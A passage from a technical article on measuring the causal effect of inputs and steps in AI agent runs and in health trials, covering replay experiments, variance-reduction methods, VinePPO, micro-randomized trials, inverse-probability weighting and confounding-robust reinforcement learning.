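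One of the failed runs had 44 steps and only one fault, a missing or incomplete email to a customer. The models proposed several repairs:

| Proposed repair | Step | Successes after repair | Successes in placebo replays | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a corrected email (the version from Grok 4.7) | 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| Look up an order | 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 points |
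| Look up a different order | 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 points |
| Change the amount of a refund | 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 points |

The original refund had been correct, so changing it did harm. A raw success rate of zero could mean either that a repair did harm or that it had no effect. But five continuations are too few to be confident about any one row, and the placebo rates in this run jump from 0 to 3 to 1 out of 5 within ten steps. The averages over all 62 failures are more reliable.

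xAI's Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, at +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest model scored +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable, though the data do not show that the models are equally good. Two thirds of the failures came from a single agent, which limits how far the scores apply to other agents.

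Canale and Soulis also tested the shortcut of always blaming the last step, which was correct for 67% to 96% of failures on earlier benchmarks that compare diagnoses with labels. When they forced OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. The simulated shop has no tool for reversing a refund, so by the last step it was probably too late to fix many mistakes.

A good repair can come after the step where the failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, making it read the policy or correcting the payment could fix the failure, and ReplayRCA accepts either repair.

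A high score also depends on two skills, choosing which step to change and choosing which action to try there. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, separated them in 30 failed runs of an agent doing simulated household tasks. For each step, Zhang tried four alternative actions, picked the one with the most successes, and then measured its effect with new continuations, because the best of four noisy results is likely to be partly luck. At the steps where the agent's model had been least confident, the chosen alternatives beat placebo replays by 8.5 points. They beat alternatives chosen in the same way at random steps by only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2 to 13. So changing the action helped, but the experiment could not show that low confidence was a useful guide to where to change it.

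### Signs of a bad estimate

Two sets of placebo replays from the same step should differ only by chance. In ReplayRCA's random-step test, the average difference was −0.6 points, which is close enough to zero. A larger difference would suggest that the restoration or the timing differs between branches. The robot study gives a reason to check, because its success rate varied over a range of 14.5 points across eleven rounds with identical code and starting seeds, when chance alone would have produced a range of roughly 9. The study found no explanation. Alternating between the two branches, instead of finishing one before starting the other, keeps such drift from looking like an effect of the input.

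Failed restorations can bias the results even if the experimenter discards them. Jobs that depend on outside websites are harder to restore than jobs that only edit local files, so the remaining sample may overrepresent local jobs. The results should include the share of runs discarded and a list of the states and random seeds that the experimenter restored.

Actions that the policy would never take can produce large but uninformative effects. Forcing a software agent to type the finished repair from an answer key would raise its success rate but reveal little about the choices the agent faces. Canale and Soulis limit this problem by deleting free-text explanations from replacement actions and shortening other text, so a diagnoser can't use them to pass instructions to the agent. Haiyue Zhang drew alternatives from the actions available at each step and, where there were fewer than four,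 recorded the effect as undefined rather than zero.

Tools with lasting side effects can make restoration impossible. A checkpoint can bring back a deleted file, but it cannot recall an email or undo a real bank payment. Replays can also interfere with each other. If the first hundred use up a website's request limit, the next hundred will get errors. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and uses simulated ones that give reproducible results. An estimate from simulated tools applies to real tools only to the extent that they respond similarly.

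## What the estimate costs and how to reduce the cost

In the replay experiment above, we estimated from 100 continuations per branch that the note's effect on one stuck job was between 10 and 34 percentage points. Narrowing that range, or making an estimate for every step of a run, takes many more continuations. The number needed depends largely on how much randomness the two branches share.

### The variance of a paired difference

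Suppose each pair consists of one continuation with the note, which earns a return of Y₁, and one without it, which earns Y₀. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two returns tend to be high or low together. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of s, an experimenter needs

n = Var(Y₁ − Y₀) / s²

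pairs. A return of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). On a stuck job, that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 with the note and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 without it. If the branches draw their luck independently, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 0.40. A standard error of 5 points then takes 0.40 / 0.05² = 160 pairs, or 320 continuations.

Now suppose both branches of each pair have the same luck, and the note never spoils a job that would have succeeded without it. Both branches succeed in 20% of pairs, only the branch with the note succeeds in another 20%, and both fail in the rest. The covariance is 0.20 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.12, so the variance falls to 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16 and 64 pairs are enough. No other way of sharing luck gives a lower variance, because the branches can't both succeed more often than the weaker one does. Sharing luck can also raise the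 variance. Under the reversed noise discussed earlier, the draws that help one branch hurt the other, so the two never succeed together. The variance is then 0.56, and 224 pairs are needed.

Small effects need many more pairs to estimate with the same relative precision. The standard error of 5 points is a quarter of the note's effect. For an input that raises success from 20% to 22%, reaching that ratio would take about 13,000 independent pairs.

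If every step of a 50-step run had the success rates of the stuck job, testing them all would take 50 × 320 = 16,000 continuations with independent branches, or 6,400 with ideally coupled ones. A continuation covers about half of the run on average, so this equals about 8,200 or 3,300 complete runs. The software repair runs that Zhang describes used about 2,000 tokens per turn. At that rate, analyzing a single run with independent branches would use over 800 million tokens. Even then, if no step had any effect, two or three of the fifty 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance.

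### Why long runs cost more

An early input may have its whole effect within a few steps, but noise accumulates in the return until the run ends. If every later step adds independent noise of variance v, the difference in return between two independent branches has variance 2Hv after H steps. Measuring the same effect with the same precision over a horizon ten times as long therefore takes ten times as many pairs of branches.

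Li and colleagues built a 100-step version of their task with a skill branch and a luck branch, and added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. The first action, which chooses the branch, is worth about 0.45 to an agent that acts correctly at the end. The noise gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, so estimating that value with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 163,000 pairs of independent branches. If both branches in a pair received identical noise, the noise would cancel. The coin toss on the luck branch would then be the only source of randomness, and about 20 pairs would be enough.

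In practice, branches stop sharing luck when they take different paths and meet different random events. Li and colleagues' method draws new noise whenever the two branches are in different states, so it cannot benefit from shared luck for the first action, but it can for the many later actions that don't change the state. At this noise level, their agent learned more reliably than every method they compared it with. Without noise, several of those methods did as well or better.

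*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* shows how quickly the benefit of sharing random draws can fade as replays get longer. In single-step replays, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger with independent random draws for the fire's spread than with the same draws in both branches. Nearly half of the credits from independent draws were also negative, although suppression can't increase burning in that simulator. Replays to the end of the episode, up to 100 steps, were noisy even with shared draws. With 16 replays per action, the measured credit was about as large as its error. Even 256 replays per action, which the study ran in one case, were too few to rank an agent's 20 actions.

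### Common random numbers

Using the same random draws in both branches is a standard simulation technique called common random numbers. Zhang notes that it can change the variance but not the quantity being estimated.

When an agent uses tools, reusing one random seed is often not enough to give each branch the same random events. If one branch makes an extra tool call, every later draw from the seed goes to a different event. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) avoids this by attaching each draw to an event, such as the second call to a particular tool about a particular order. If an outage affects that call in one branch, it affects the same call in the others, however many calls came before it.

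Sakib tested this on a small language model that handled customer requests in a simulated back office, where a quarter of eligible tool calls could go wrong. Differences in which calls failed explained 33% to 38% of the variance in reward at the start of training. Giving two runs the same failures removes that part of the variance from their comparison. Without this, the same precision would take 1.5 to 1.6 times as many comparisons. The rest of the variance came from the model's choices, which Sakib left independent between runs, and from how those choices interacted with the failures.

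Branches can also share the random numbers used to sample the model's tokens. With the Gumbel method described earlier, two branches that do this will usually pick the same token if they give the candidate tokens similar probabilities. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that this only requires running both with the same seed, so it adds no computation.

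They used coupling to compare models rather than inputs. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare two Llama models of different sizes by 40% for the same error. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and almost disappeared for very different ones. Two branches of a replay use the same model, which favors coupling, but the note changes the probabilities of the words that follow it, which may make coupling less effective.

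*Gumbel Substitution* (2026) gives a bound that helps estimate how long the two branches keep producing the same tokens. Let d be the total variation distance between the branches' token probabilities, which is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one set into the other. At each position, the branches pick different tokens with a probability between d and 2d/(1 + d). If the note moves 2% of the probability at every position, the chance that both branches produce the same 100 tokens is between 2% and 13%. After the first difference, the two texts can diverge further, and even a sentence that appears in both may start at different positions and so be sampled with different random numbers.

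Common random numbers also require control over the randomness, which experimenters rarely have with live websites. Each pair needs a new seed, because reusing one seed for every pair would measure the note's effect under only one set of chance events. Sharing events also makes the estimate of the average success rate less precise. When shared events account for a third of the variance, eight runs under the same events give about as precise an estimate as 2.4 independent runs.

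A more precise comparison does not always give a more precise training update. Sakib constructs an example in which sharing randomness reduces the variance of reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the update. In the back-office agent, sharing reduced the update's variance by 40% to 63% for tool failures. The effect on learning was less clear. Average success over the course of training improved, but not in all three pairs of training runs, so the result did not meet the requirement Sakib had set in advance.

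### Ending the branches early

Two branches with shared randomness sometimes reach the same state again. From then on, their rewards are identical, so the experimenter can stop both without biasing the estimate. *Look Back* (2026) describes rMC, a method that does this for tasks with a finite number of states. The method is less useful for a language-model agent, because the note stays in one branch's transcript and may influence any later step.

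A more widely applicable shortcut is to stop after a few steps and use a learned value function to predict the rest of the return. Suppose that after five steps, a stuck job has either recovered and has an 80% chance of success, or has no chance of success. Half of the jobs with the note recover, compared with a quarter of those without it, which gives the usual success rates of 40% and 20%. Scoring each branch by its predicted chance of success removes the randomness of the remaining steps. The variance falls from 0.40 to 0.28, so 112 independent pairs are enough instead of 160. If a full continuation takes 25 steps, the total falls from 8,000 agent steps to 1,120.

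Using a value function biases the estimate if its predictions are wrong. Suppose it understates the difference between outcomes, predicting 70% for recovered jobs and 10% for the others. The estimated effect is then (50% − 25%) × (70% − 10%) = 15 points instead of 20, however many pairs the experimenter runs. The bias can reach twice the function's largest error if it overestimates one branch and underestimates the other by that amount.

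Li and colleagues derive a bound for a method that blends predictions made at different points in the run:

|bias| ≤ [2γ(1 − λ) / (1 − γλ)] × largest error of the value function

λ sets how much the estimate relies on simulated rewards. At λ = 0, it uses one simulated step and then the prediction. At λ = 1, it uses no predictions and has no bias. With γ = 0.99 and prediction errors of up to 5 points, the bound on the bias is 9.9 points at λ = 0, 9.1 at λ = 0.9 and 5.0 at λ = 0.99. Most of the reduction in the bound therefore comes only when the branches run nearly to the end, which saves little computation.

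Stopping early without a prediction is riskier, because it treats all later effects as zero. The one-step credit in the wildfire study, for example, omits the spread that a crew's fireline blocks in later steps.

### Sharing continuations and choosing what to test

Comparisons of several alternatives with the original action at one step can share a single placebo branch. With four alternatives and 160 continuations per branch, sharing reduces the total from 1,280 continuations to 800. But if the placebo branch's returns are low by chance, all four alternatives will look too good.

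Neighboring steps can also share continuations. When the reference value uses a fresh draw from the policy, a continuation from just after step 7 is also a continuation from just before step 8. Sharing them cuts the number of continuations needed for a long run almost in half. However, an overestimate at that point then raises the credit of step 7 and lowers the credit of step 8 by the same amount.

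The experimenter can also test every step briefly and then study only the promising ones. Suppose that 5 of the 50 steps raise success from 20% to 40% and the others have no effect. The experimenter runs ten independent pairs for each step, keeps the steps with an observed improvement of at least 20 points, and runs 160 new pairs for each of those. On average, this takes about 2,400 pairs instead of 8,000. But the first round keeps a useful step only 60% of the time, so it misses two of the five on average. It also keeps 20% of the useless steps, which is why the second round needs new data.

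It would be better to identify the steps that matter without extra computation, but any indicator used for this needs testing too. In Haiyue Zhang's experiment, described above, choosing steps where the model had low confidence gave no clear gain over choosing steps at random.

### Predicting effects instead of rerunning

A predictor trained on earlier runs can estimate an effect without any new continuations. However, a model can predict returns well and still predict the differences between them badly. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* tested four critics, networks that predict the team's return for each action an agent could take. The critics explained 91% to 95% of the variance in return, but the credit they gave individual actions was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit measured by replay.

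One reason is that random events can affect the return far more than any one agent's action, so a small error in the predicted return can be large compared with the action's effect. The critics also learned only from actions the agents had taken. In 19 to 47 of the 64 test cases, depending on the critic, all 20 actions led to the same return in every replay, but the critic still gave them different credits.

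Pan and Schölkopf instead train a network to predict advantages directly from stored experience. On 47 Atari games, their agent performed about as well as Rainbow, an established method, with a tenth of the data. The comparison is evidence that the agent learns efficiently, but it does not test whether the individual advantage estimates are accurate.

Meng and colleagues combine prediction with reruns. Their method predicts a credit d for every decision and replays each decision with a known probability q. If it does not replay the decision, it keeps d. If it does, and the two branches differ by D, the credit becomes

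d + (D − d) / q

Dividing by q makes up for the decisions that the method did not replay, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictor is poor. Its variance is

σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²

where σ² is the variance of one replayed difference and Δ is the true effect. A better predictor reduces only the second term. For the note on a stuck job, with independent branches and a replay probability of 25%, a perfect prediction gives a variance of 1.60, while a prediction of zero gives 1.72. So even perfect prediction reduces the variance by only 7%. With ideally coupled branches, it would reduce it by 16%. Most of the noise comes from the replays themselves.

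Rare checks can also produce extreme values. If the predicted credit is 0.1, the replay probability is 5% and the branches differ by 1, the corrected credit is 18.1, although no true effect in this task can exceed 1.

Meng and colleagues replay a decision more often when its prediction is uncertain, when an error would strongly affect training, and when the continuations take little compute. In an artificial task where they could calculate the exact credits, the predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116, and their corrected method reduced it to 0.067. Replaying all decisions with equal probability gave a slightly lower error of 0.065, but their allocation gave training updates with 7% less squared error. The best way to allocate reruns therefore depends on whether the purpose is to report effects or to train on them.

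### VinePPO

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured what such continuations cost in training. They modified PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common training algorithm in which a value network predicts the return from each point. VinePPO replaces the network's prediction with the average result of K new continuations:

V̂(s) = (R₁ + … + R_K) / K

Here s is the math problem plus the solution so far, and each R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The credit for a reasoning step is V̂ after the step minus V̂ before it. Every token in the step receives this credit, so the method doesn't need a separate estimate for each token.

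The default is nine continuations per point in the solution. When the model's chance of success is 50%, V̂ has a standard error of 17 percentage points. For a step that leaves the chance at 50%, the credit's standard error is 24 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 would take 200 continuations per point in the solution. Nine are therefore too few to judge a single step when the outcome is still uncertain, but training combines many such estimates, and their errors tend to average out. The noise also shrinks to zero as the chance of success approaches 0% or 100%.

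Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters on two sets of math problems. Each round of training took up to twice as long with VinePPO as with PPO for the larger model, and up to five times as long for the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer rounds, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time for the larger model and one third for the smaller. Both algorithms used settings tuned for PPO. In tests on the smaller model, increasing K from 1 to 3 to 9 raised accuracy and shortened the total time to reach a given accuracy.

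The comparison also showed that PPO's value network had the same problem as the wildfire critics. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in return, which normally indicates a good predictor. But when Kazemnejad and colleagues used it to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training.

Extra continuations help only if some of them succeed. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) includes VinePPO among its methods for tasks where the model never earns a reward. If all nine continuations fail at every point, every V̂ is zero, so every step gets zero credit, even those that brought the model closer to a solution.

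VinePPO returns to an earlier point by feeding the text back to the model, so its value estimates include the extra noise that Matteson measured for re-fed text. In a math problem, the text is nearly the whole state. For an agent whose tools respond unpredictably, the change in V̂ across a step would also include chance variation in the environment's response. Separating that variation from the effect of the agent's action would require running the same tool call several times.

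### Costs compared

The reruns in this table are for a standard error of 5 points on a stuck job, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Method | Reruns needed | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent branches | 160 pairs | None | 0.40 per pair |
| Common random numbers | 64 pairs at best | None | 0.16 per pair at best; close to 0.40 once the branches diverge |
| Stopping when branches merge | As many pairs, but shorter | None if the complete states match | Same as common random numbers |
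| Value function after five steps | 112 shorter pairs in the example | Up to twice the largest prediction error | 0.28 per pair in the example |
| One placebo branch for four alternatives | 800 continuations instead of 1,280 | None | Same for each comparison, but the errors are linked |
| Brief test of 50 steps, then a full test of some | About 2,400 pairs instead of 8,000 | Missed steps count as having no effect | Same for the steps that pass |
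| Predictor with random replays | A share q of all decisions | None if q is known and the predictor is fixed beforehand | At least σ²/q per decision; very large when q is small |
| VinePPO | 9 continuations per point | None for values under re-fed text | Standard error of up to about 24 points per step |
| Predictor alone | None | Unknown without replays to check it; credit 9 to 42 times too large in the wildfire study | No replay noise, but varies with the training data |

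## Estimating the effect when runs cannot be repeated

When experimenters cannot restore a run, they may have only a log of finished runs. They can still estimate the input's average effect from the log if the input was set partly at random, with known probabilities. The easiest way to ensure this is to add randomness to the input deliberately.

### Randomizing the input as the agent works

Whenever the memory system could show its note, it shows it at random with a known probability and records that probability. Every job runs only once. The only drawback is that some jobs miss a note that would have helped or receive one that does not help.

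Health researchers call this design a micro-randomized trial and use it to test the messages that phone apps send. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Russell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes HeartSteps, a trial in which 37 sedentary people used an activity app for 42 days. Five times a day, the app suggested light activity with a probability of 0.6, unless the person was driving or already walking. The outcome was the number of steps the person took in the next 30 minutes.

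Such trials estimate the causal excursion effect:

β(t, s) = E[Y(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 1) − Y(A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s]

Y(…) is the outcome that would follow a given sequence of treatments. A₁ to Aₜ₋₁ are the earlier treatments, which the trial assigned at random, and the final 1 or 0 is the treatment at time t. Iₜ = 1 means the person is available, and Sₜ is the part of the history that the researchers choose to hold fixed. The "excursion" is a single departure from the trial's schedule.

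The formula averages over everything in the history that S leaves out. If S is empty, the note's effect is 15 points. If S includes the situation, the effect is 20 points for stuck jobs and 10 for jobs on track. All three are valid effects, so S doesn't have to include everything that changes the note's usefulness.

Weighted and centered least squares estimates the excursion effect with a regression:

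1. Keep only the decision points at which the person was available.
2. Choose some summaries Z of the history that help predict the outcome, such as the step count in the previous 30 minutes.
3. Subtract the probability of treatment, p, from the treatment indicator A. In HeartSteps, a suggestion becomes 0.4 and no suggestion becomes −0.6.
4. Regress the outcome on Z and on (A − p)S. The coefficients on (A − p)S give the effect.
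5. Calculate standard errors that allow for correlation between outcomes from the same person.

Because of the centering in step 3, a poor choice of Z makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Given the history, A − p averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with anything that happened before the treatment. Standard multilevel models lack this protection. Qian and colleagues show that such models can give biased estimates when a predictor, such as the recent step count, depends on earlier treatments.

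When the treatment probability depends on parts of the history outside S, Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, weight each decision point's contribution by p̃(A | S) / p(A | H), where H is the full history and p̃ is a treatment probability based on S alone. They also use p̃ for the centering. HeartSteps had a constant treatment probability, so every weight was 1.

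In HeartSteps, a suggestion raised the step count over the next half hour by about 14% on average. The 95% interval ran from just below zero to about 31%, so the trial did not firmly establish an average benefit. The effect also declined during the trial. A model in which the effect changes steadily with time estimated it at +66% on the first day, +16% on day 21 and −21% on the last day. The decline was statistically significant, though the last-day figure depends on assuming a straight-line trend. The researchers responded with a second trial, in which the app sends fewer suggestions to people for whom they seem to be losing their effect.

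### Effects on distant outcomes

The step count over the next half hour is closer to an immediate reward than to a return. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extends the method to an outcome measured at the end of the study. It compares two policies that follow the trial's schedule except at time t, when one always treats and the other never does. This comparison gives the effect of an input on return, with the trial's schedule as the continuation policy.

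An input's effect on long-run return includes consequences that a short-term outcome would miss. Suppose an early note directly raises a job's chance of success by 10 percentage points but takes up space in the prompt, which lowers the chance of having room for a later note by 50 percentage points. If the system adds a later note half the time when there is room, and that note raises the chance of success by 8 points, the early note's total effect is 10 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 8 points.

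The effect also depends on how often treatment is given during the trial. Suppose each note adds 10 points, but each pair of consecutive notes subtracts 4 because the agent pays less attention. Under Qian's model of this fatigue, if the system shows notes with probability p, a note in the middle of a run has an effect of 10 − 8p points, which is 9.2 at p = 0.1 and 2.8 at p = 0.9. An excursion effect therefore indicates whether to treat more or less often than in the trial, but does not compare always treating with never treating.

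When Qian applied this method to habit formation in HeartSteps, early suggestions had a larger long-term effect than later ones, even though they were further from the final measurement. This fits the decline in the short-term effect. But each of the 37 participants contributes up to 210 short-term outcomes and only one final outcome, so the sample is small for estimating long-term effects. Most trials, including *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), still report immediate outcomes.

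### Logs without designed randomization

If nobody planned the randomization, the log can still give the right answer under three assumptions:

- **Consistency.** A job that received the note had the outcome that it would have had if an experimenter had shown it the same note. This fails if "the note" covers several different texts.
- **Exchangeability given history.** Among jobs with the same recorded history, those with and without the note would have done equally well under the same treatment. This fails if the memory system used information that the log lacks.
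- **Positivity.** Every recorded history had some chance of each value of the input.

The usual methods also assume that one run's treatment does not affect another run. Software agents that share a memory store can violate this assumption, because a note in one job may change what the agent saves for the next.

Analysts can check positivity in the log, at least for common histories. Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues (2014) point out in *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that a sequentially randomized trial guarantees exchangeability by design, but no observational data can verify it.

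Inverse-probability weighting uses these assumptions to rebalance the log. Each job gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability, given its history, of the note value that it received. For 1,000 jobs in the running example, the calculation is:

| Jobs | Number | Successes | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck, with note | 400 | 160 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 200 |
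| On track, with note | 100 | 90 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 450 |
| Stuck, without note | 100 | 20 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 100 |
| On track, without note | 400 | 320 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 400 |

After weighting, half of the jobs in each group are stuck. The success rates are 650/1,000 = 65% with the note and 500/1,000 = 50% without it, which gives the true effect of +15 points instead of the raw difference of −18. Splitting the jobs by situation gives the same result here. Weighting is more practical when the history has too many possible values to split the jobs by, because it requires only a model of how the input got its value.

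Large weights make the estimate less precise. If the system had shown the note on 99% of stuck jobs, five jobs without it would have to represent 500. If the log did not record each job's situation, every job would have the same weight of 2 and the estimate would go back to −18.

### One weight instead of many

Suppose the memory system flips a fair coin at each of ten points in a job, and the log contains 10,000 jobs. To estimate the success rate if every job received all ten notes, one has to reweight whole sequences. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, give the formula:

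E[Y under rule d] = E[ Y × Πⱼ 1{Aⱼ = dⱼ(Hⱼ)} / Πⱼ P(Aⱼ | Hⱼ) ]

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the logged treatment matches the rule and 0 otherwise. Only one job in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 received all ten notes, so the estimate would use only about ten jobs, each with a weight of 1,024. With 50 decision points, the log would almost certainly contain no matching job.

The effect of the third note alone is much easier to estimate. About 5,000 jobs received it and 5,000 did not, and each has a weight of 2. The other nine decisions need no weights because the coin sets them in the same way in the log and in the hypothetical experiment. Their probabilities cancel, which leaves

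P(run | do(A₃ = 1)) / P(run) = 1{A₃ = 1} / P(A₃ | H₃)

The cancellation works only if the continuation policy is the one that produced the log. To estimate how the third note affects a job that receives no later notes, we would also need to weight the seven later decisions, which would leave only about 39 usable jobs with the third note and 39 without it. Using a single weight also does not reduce the noise that accumulates in the return over a long run.

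### Blip functions, Q-learning and A-learning

Another approach is to model the effect directly. The epidemiologist James Robins used the term "blip" for the effect of one treatment compared with no treatment, given the full history. His original version assumes no further treatment afterwards, while a later version assumes the best treatment at every remaining step. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (Qian, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) explains that the excursion effect is an average of blips over histories.

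For a treatment that is either given or not, the expected return is the return without treatment plus the blip:

Q(h, a) = m(h) + a × C(h)

In the note example, the baseline m is 0.20 for stuck jobs and 0.80 for jobs on track, while the note's effect C is 0.20 and 0.10 respectively. The baseline therefore differs by 0.60 between the two kinds of job, but the effect differs by only 0.10. We need only C to decide whether to show the note.

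Q-learning, in its statistical form, models all of Q. It starts at the last decision and fits a regression for the outcome. It then replaces each person's outcome with the predicted outcome under the best last treatment, moves back one decision and repeats. If the model for m is wrong, the error can spread into C and into every earlier decision.

A-learning (for "advantage learning") also works backwards, but it models only C and the probability of treatment. It chooses the parameters ψ of C so that

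Σ [Y − A × C(H; ψ)] × [A − P(A = 1 | H)] × ∂C/∂ψ = 0

With the right C, subtracting the treatment's effect from Y leaves a remainder that does not depend on the treatment. The second bracket uses the same centering as HeartSteps, so the model of m again does not have to be correct.

Wang and Tom compare the methods on simulated HIV patients. A patient has two treatment decisions, each based on a count of CD4 immune cells. The best rule is to treat when the count is below 250 at the first decision and below 360 at the second. The table gives average estimates over 1,000 simulated studies of 1,000 patients each, with standard deviations in brackets.

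| Method | First threshold (true value 250) | Second threshold (true value 360) | Patients with both decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 199 (16) | 319 (13) | 92% |
| A-learning | 249 (9) | 359 (9) | 98% |
| Whole-sequence weighting | 260 (79) | 390 (62) | Not reported |

Doubling the sample from 500 to 1,000 patients barely changed the Q-learning thresholds, so their error was bias. Q-learning used straight-line models for a baseline that bends at the thresholds. The A-learning version in the table also included a straight-line baseline, which was wrong but still reduced the first threshold's standard deviation from 36, with no baseline model, to 9. Whole-sequence weighting was noisy even with only two decisions.

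A-learning has an advantage in the simulation because Wang and Tom gave it correct models of the effect and of the treatment probabilities. In a second simulation with three decisions, its effect model was wrong too, and it made all three decisions correctly for 71% of patients, compared with 66% for Q-learning. A more flexible, tree-based model of the effect reached 75%. Errors in the thresholds also affect outcomes less than they might seem to, because patients close to a threshold do about equally well with or without treatment.

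When the history contains hundreds of variables, simple regressions may not be enough. Lewis and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation*, use machine learning to predict both the outcome and the treatments from the history. They subtract these predictions from the actual values and estimate the last treatment's effect from what remains. They then subtract that effect from the outcome and repeat the process for the treatment before it. Fitting the prediction models on one half of the data and applying them to the other half limits how much their errors affect the estimates.

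This method avoids products of weights by assuming a form for the blips, such as a constant effect per unit of treatment. The bound on its estimation error still grows exponentially with the number of steps if a random change in one treatment strongly affects the later treatments, but much more slowly if that influence fades quickly.

### Hidden causes: bounds and pessimistic learning

When an unrecorded cause breaks exchangeability, we can still put bounds on the answer. Suppose the log shows which jobs were stuck, but something else may also have influenced whether the memory system showed the note. Among stuck jobs, 80% received the note, and 40% of those succeeded. We don't know how the other 20% would have done with it. The success rate from showing the note on every stuck job would therefore be between 0.8 × 40% = 32%, if all of those jobs would have failed, and 52%, if all would have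 succeeded.

By the same reasoning, the success rate without the note is between 4% and 84%, so the effect is between −52 and +48 points. Without further assumptions, such bounds on a success rate can never show whether an effect is positive or negative, but they can still help with a decision. Stuck jobs currently succeed 36% of the time, so always showing the note for these jobs would lower that rate by at most 4 points and might raise it by as much as 16.

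Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the lower bound into DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate action values. Their Causal-DQN learns from another agent's recorded play. For the action that the other agent took, it uses the normal learning target, which is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For every other action, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state, which it finds by sampling states and taking the one with the lowest value. Averaged over the log, this gives

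lower bound(s, x) = P(x | s) × [normal target] + P(not x | s) × [a + γ × worst value]

where a is the lowest possible reward. The agent then picks the action with the highest lower bound.

This rule favors whatever the recorded agent did often. In the note example, the lower bounds for stuck jobs are 0.32 with the note and 0.04 without it, so the rule shows the note. For jobs on track, they are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 with the note and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without it, so the rule leaves the note out, although it would help. The success rate is then 60%, compared with 59% for the recorded agent and 65% if every job received the note. If the learner can't observe whether a job is stuck or on track, the bounds are 0.25 with the note and 0.34 without it, so the rule never shows the note and the success rate drops to 50%. The method guarantees a minimum return, which may be lower than the return of the policy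 that produced the log.

Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on twelve Atari games. A strong agent played with the full screen visible, while the learners saw the same play with parts of the screen hidden. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the strong agent tended to aim for the center only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so a learner that can't see the opponent overestimates the value of center shots. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the strong agent scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04, and ordinary DQN trained on the same data averaged 0.10.

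Confounding probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A DQN agent that played the masked games itself had no confounded data but averaged only 0.13 after the same million steps, though Li and colleagues note that it begins to learn after about three million. Some of Causal-DQN's success may also come from imitation, since it favors the strong agent's usual actions. The guarantee also assumes bounded rewards and hidden factors drawn afresh at every step. The opponent's position in *Pong* carries over from one frame to the next, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply there.

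DoSAC, from Vo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Policy Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, tries to adjust for hidden causes instead of assuming the worst. It modifies soft actor-critic, a training method that rewards an agent both for its return and for keeping its actions varied. It assumes that a hidden factor influences successive actions, and that the previous state and action block every path by which this factor links the current state to the current action. The policy that it aims for is

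π(a | do(s)) = average of P(a | s, previous state, previous action) over all previous states and actions

This describes how the agent would act if someone set its state. It is not the effect of an action on return.

DoSAC uses a neural network to infer the previous state and action from the current state instead of looking them up. The adjustment requires an average over all pasts, weighted by how often they occur overall. Weighting them by how likely they are given the current state returns the ordinary policy π(a | s), so perfect inferences would remove no confounding. In the note example, weighting stuck and on-track jobs equally gives the correct 65% success rate with the note. Weighting them by their shares among jobs with the note, 80% and 20%, gives the confounded 50% again.

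In simulated robot tasks, DoSAC outperformed soft actor-critic. After training with random noise added to its actions, DoSAC averaged 2,252 points on a four-legged robot tested without noise, compared with 1,553 for soft actor-critic. When tested with noise, the scores were 45 and 39, respectively. But this noise affects the return only by altering the robot's movements and doesn't influence which action the agent chooses. The experiments therefore test how well the agent copes with disturbed actions, but don't show whether DoSAC can correct for a hidden common cause. Vo and colleagues warn that guessing the past may not be enough in very random or partly observed environments, and that the method assumes hidden influences stay the same over time.

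## Inputs that duplicate or depend on one another

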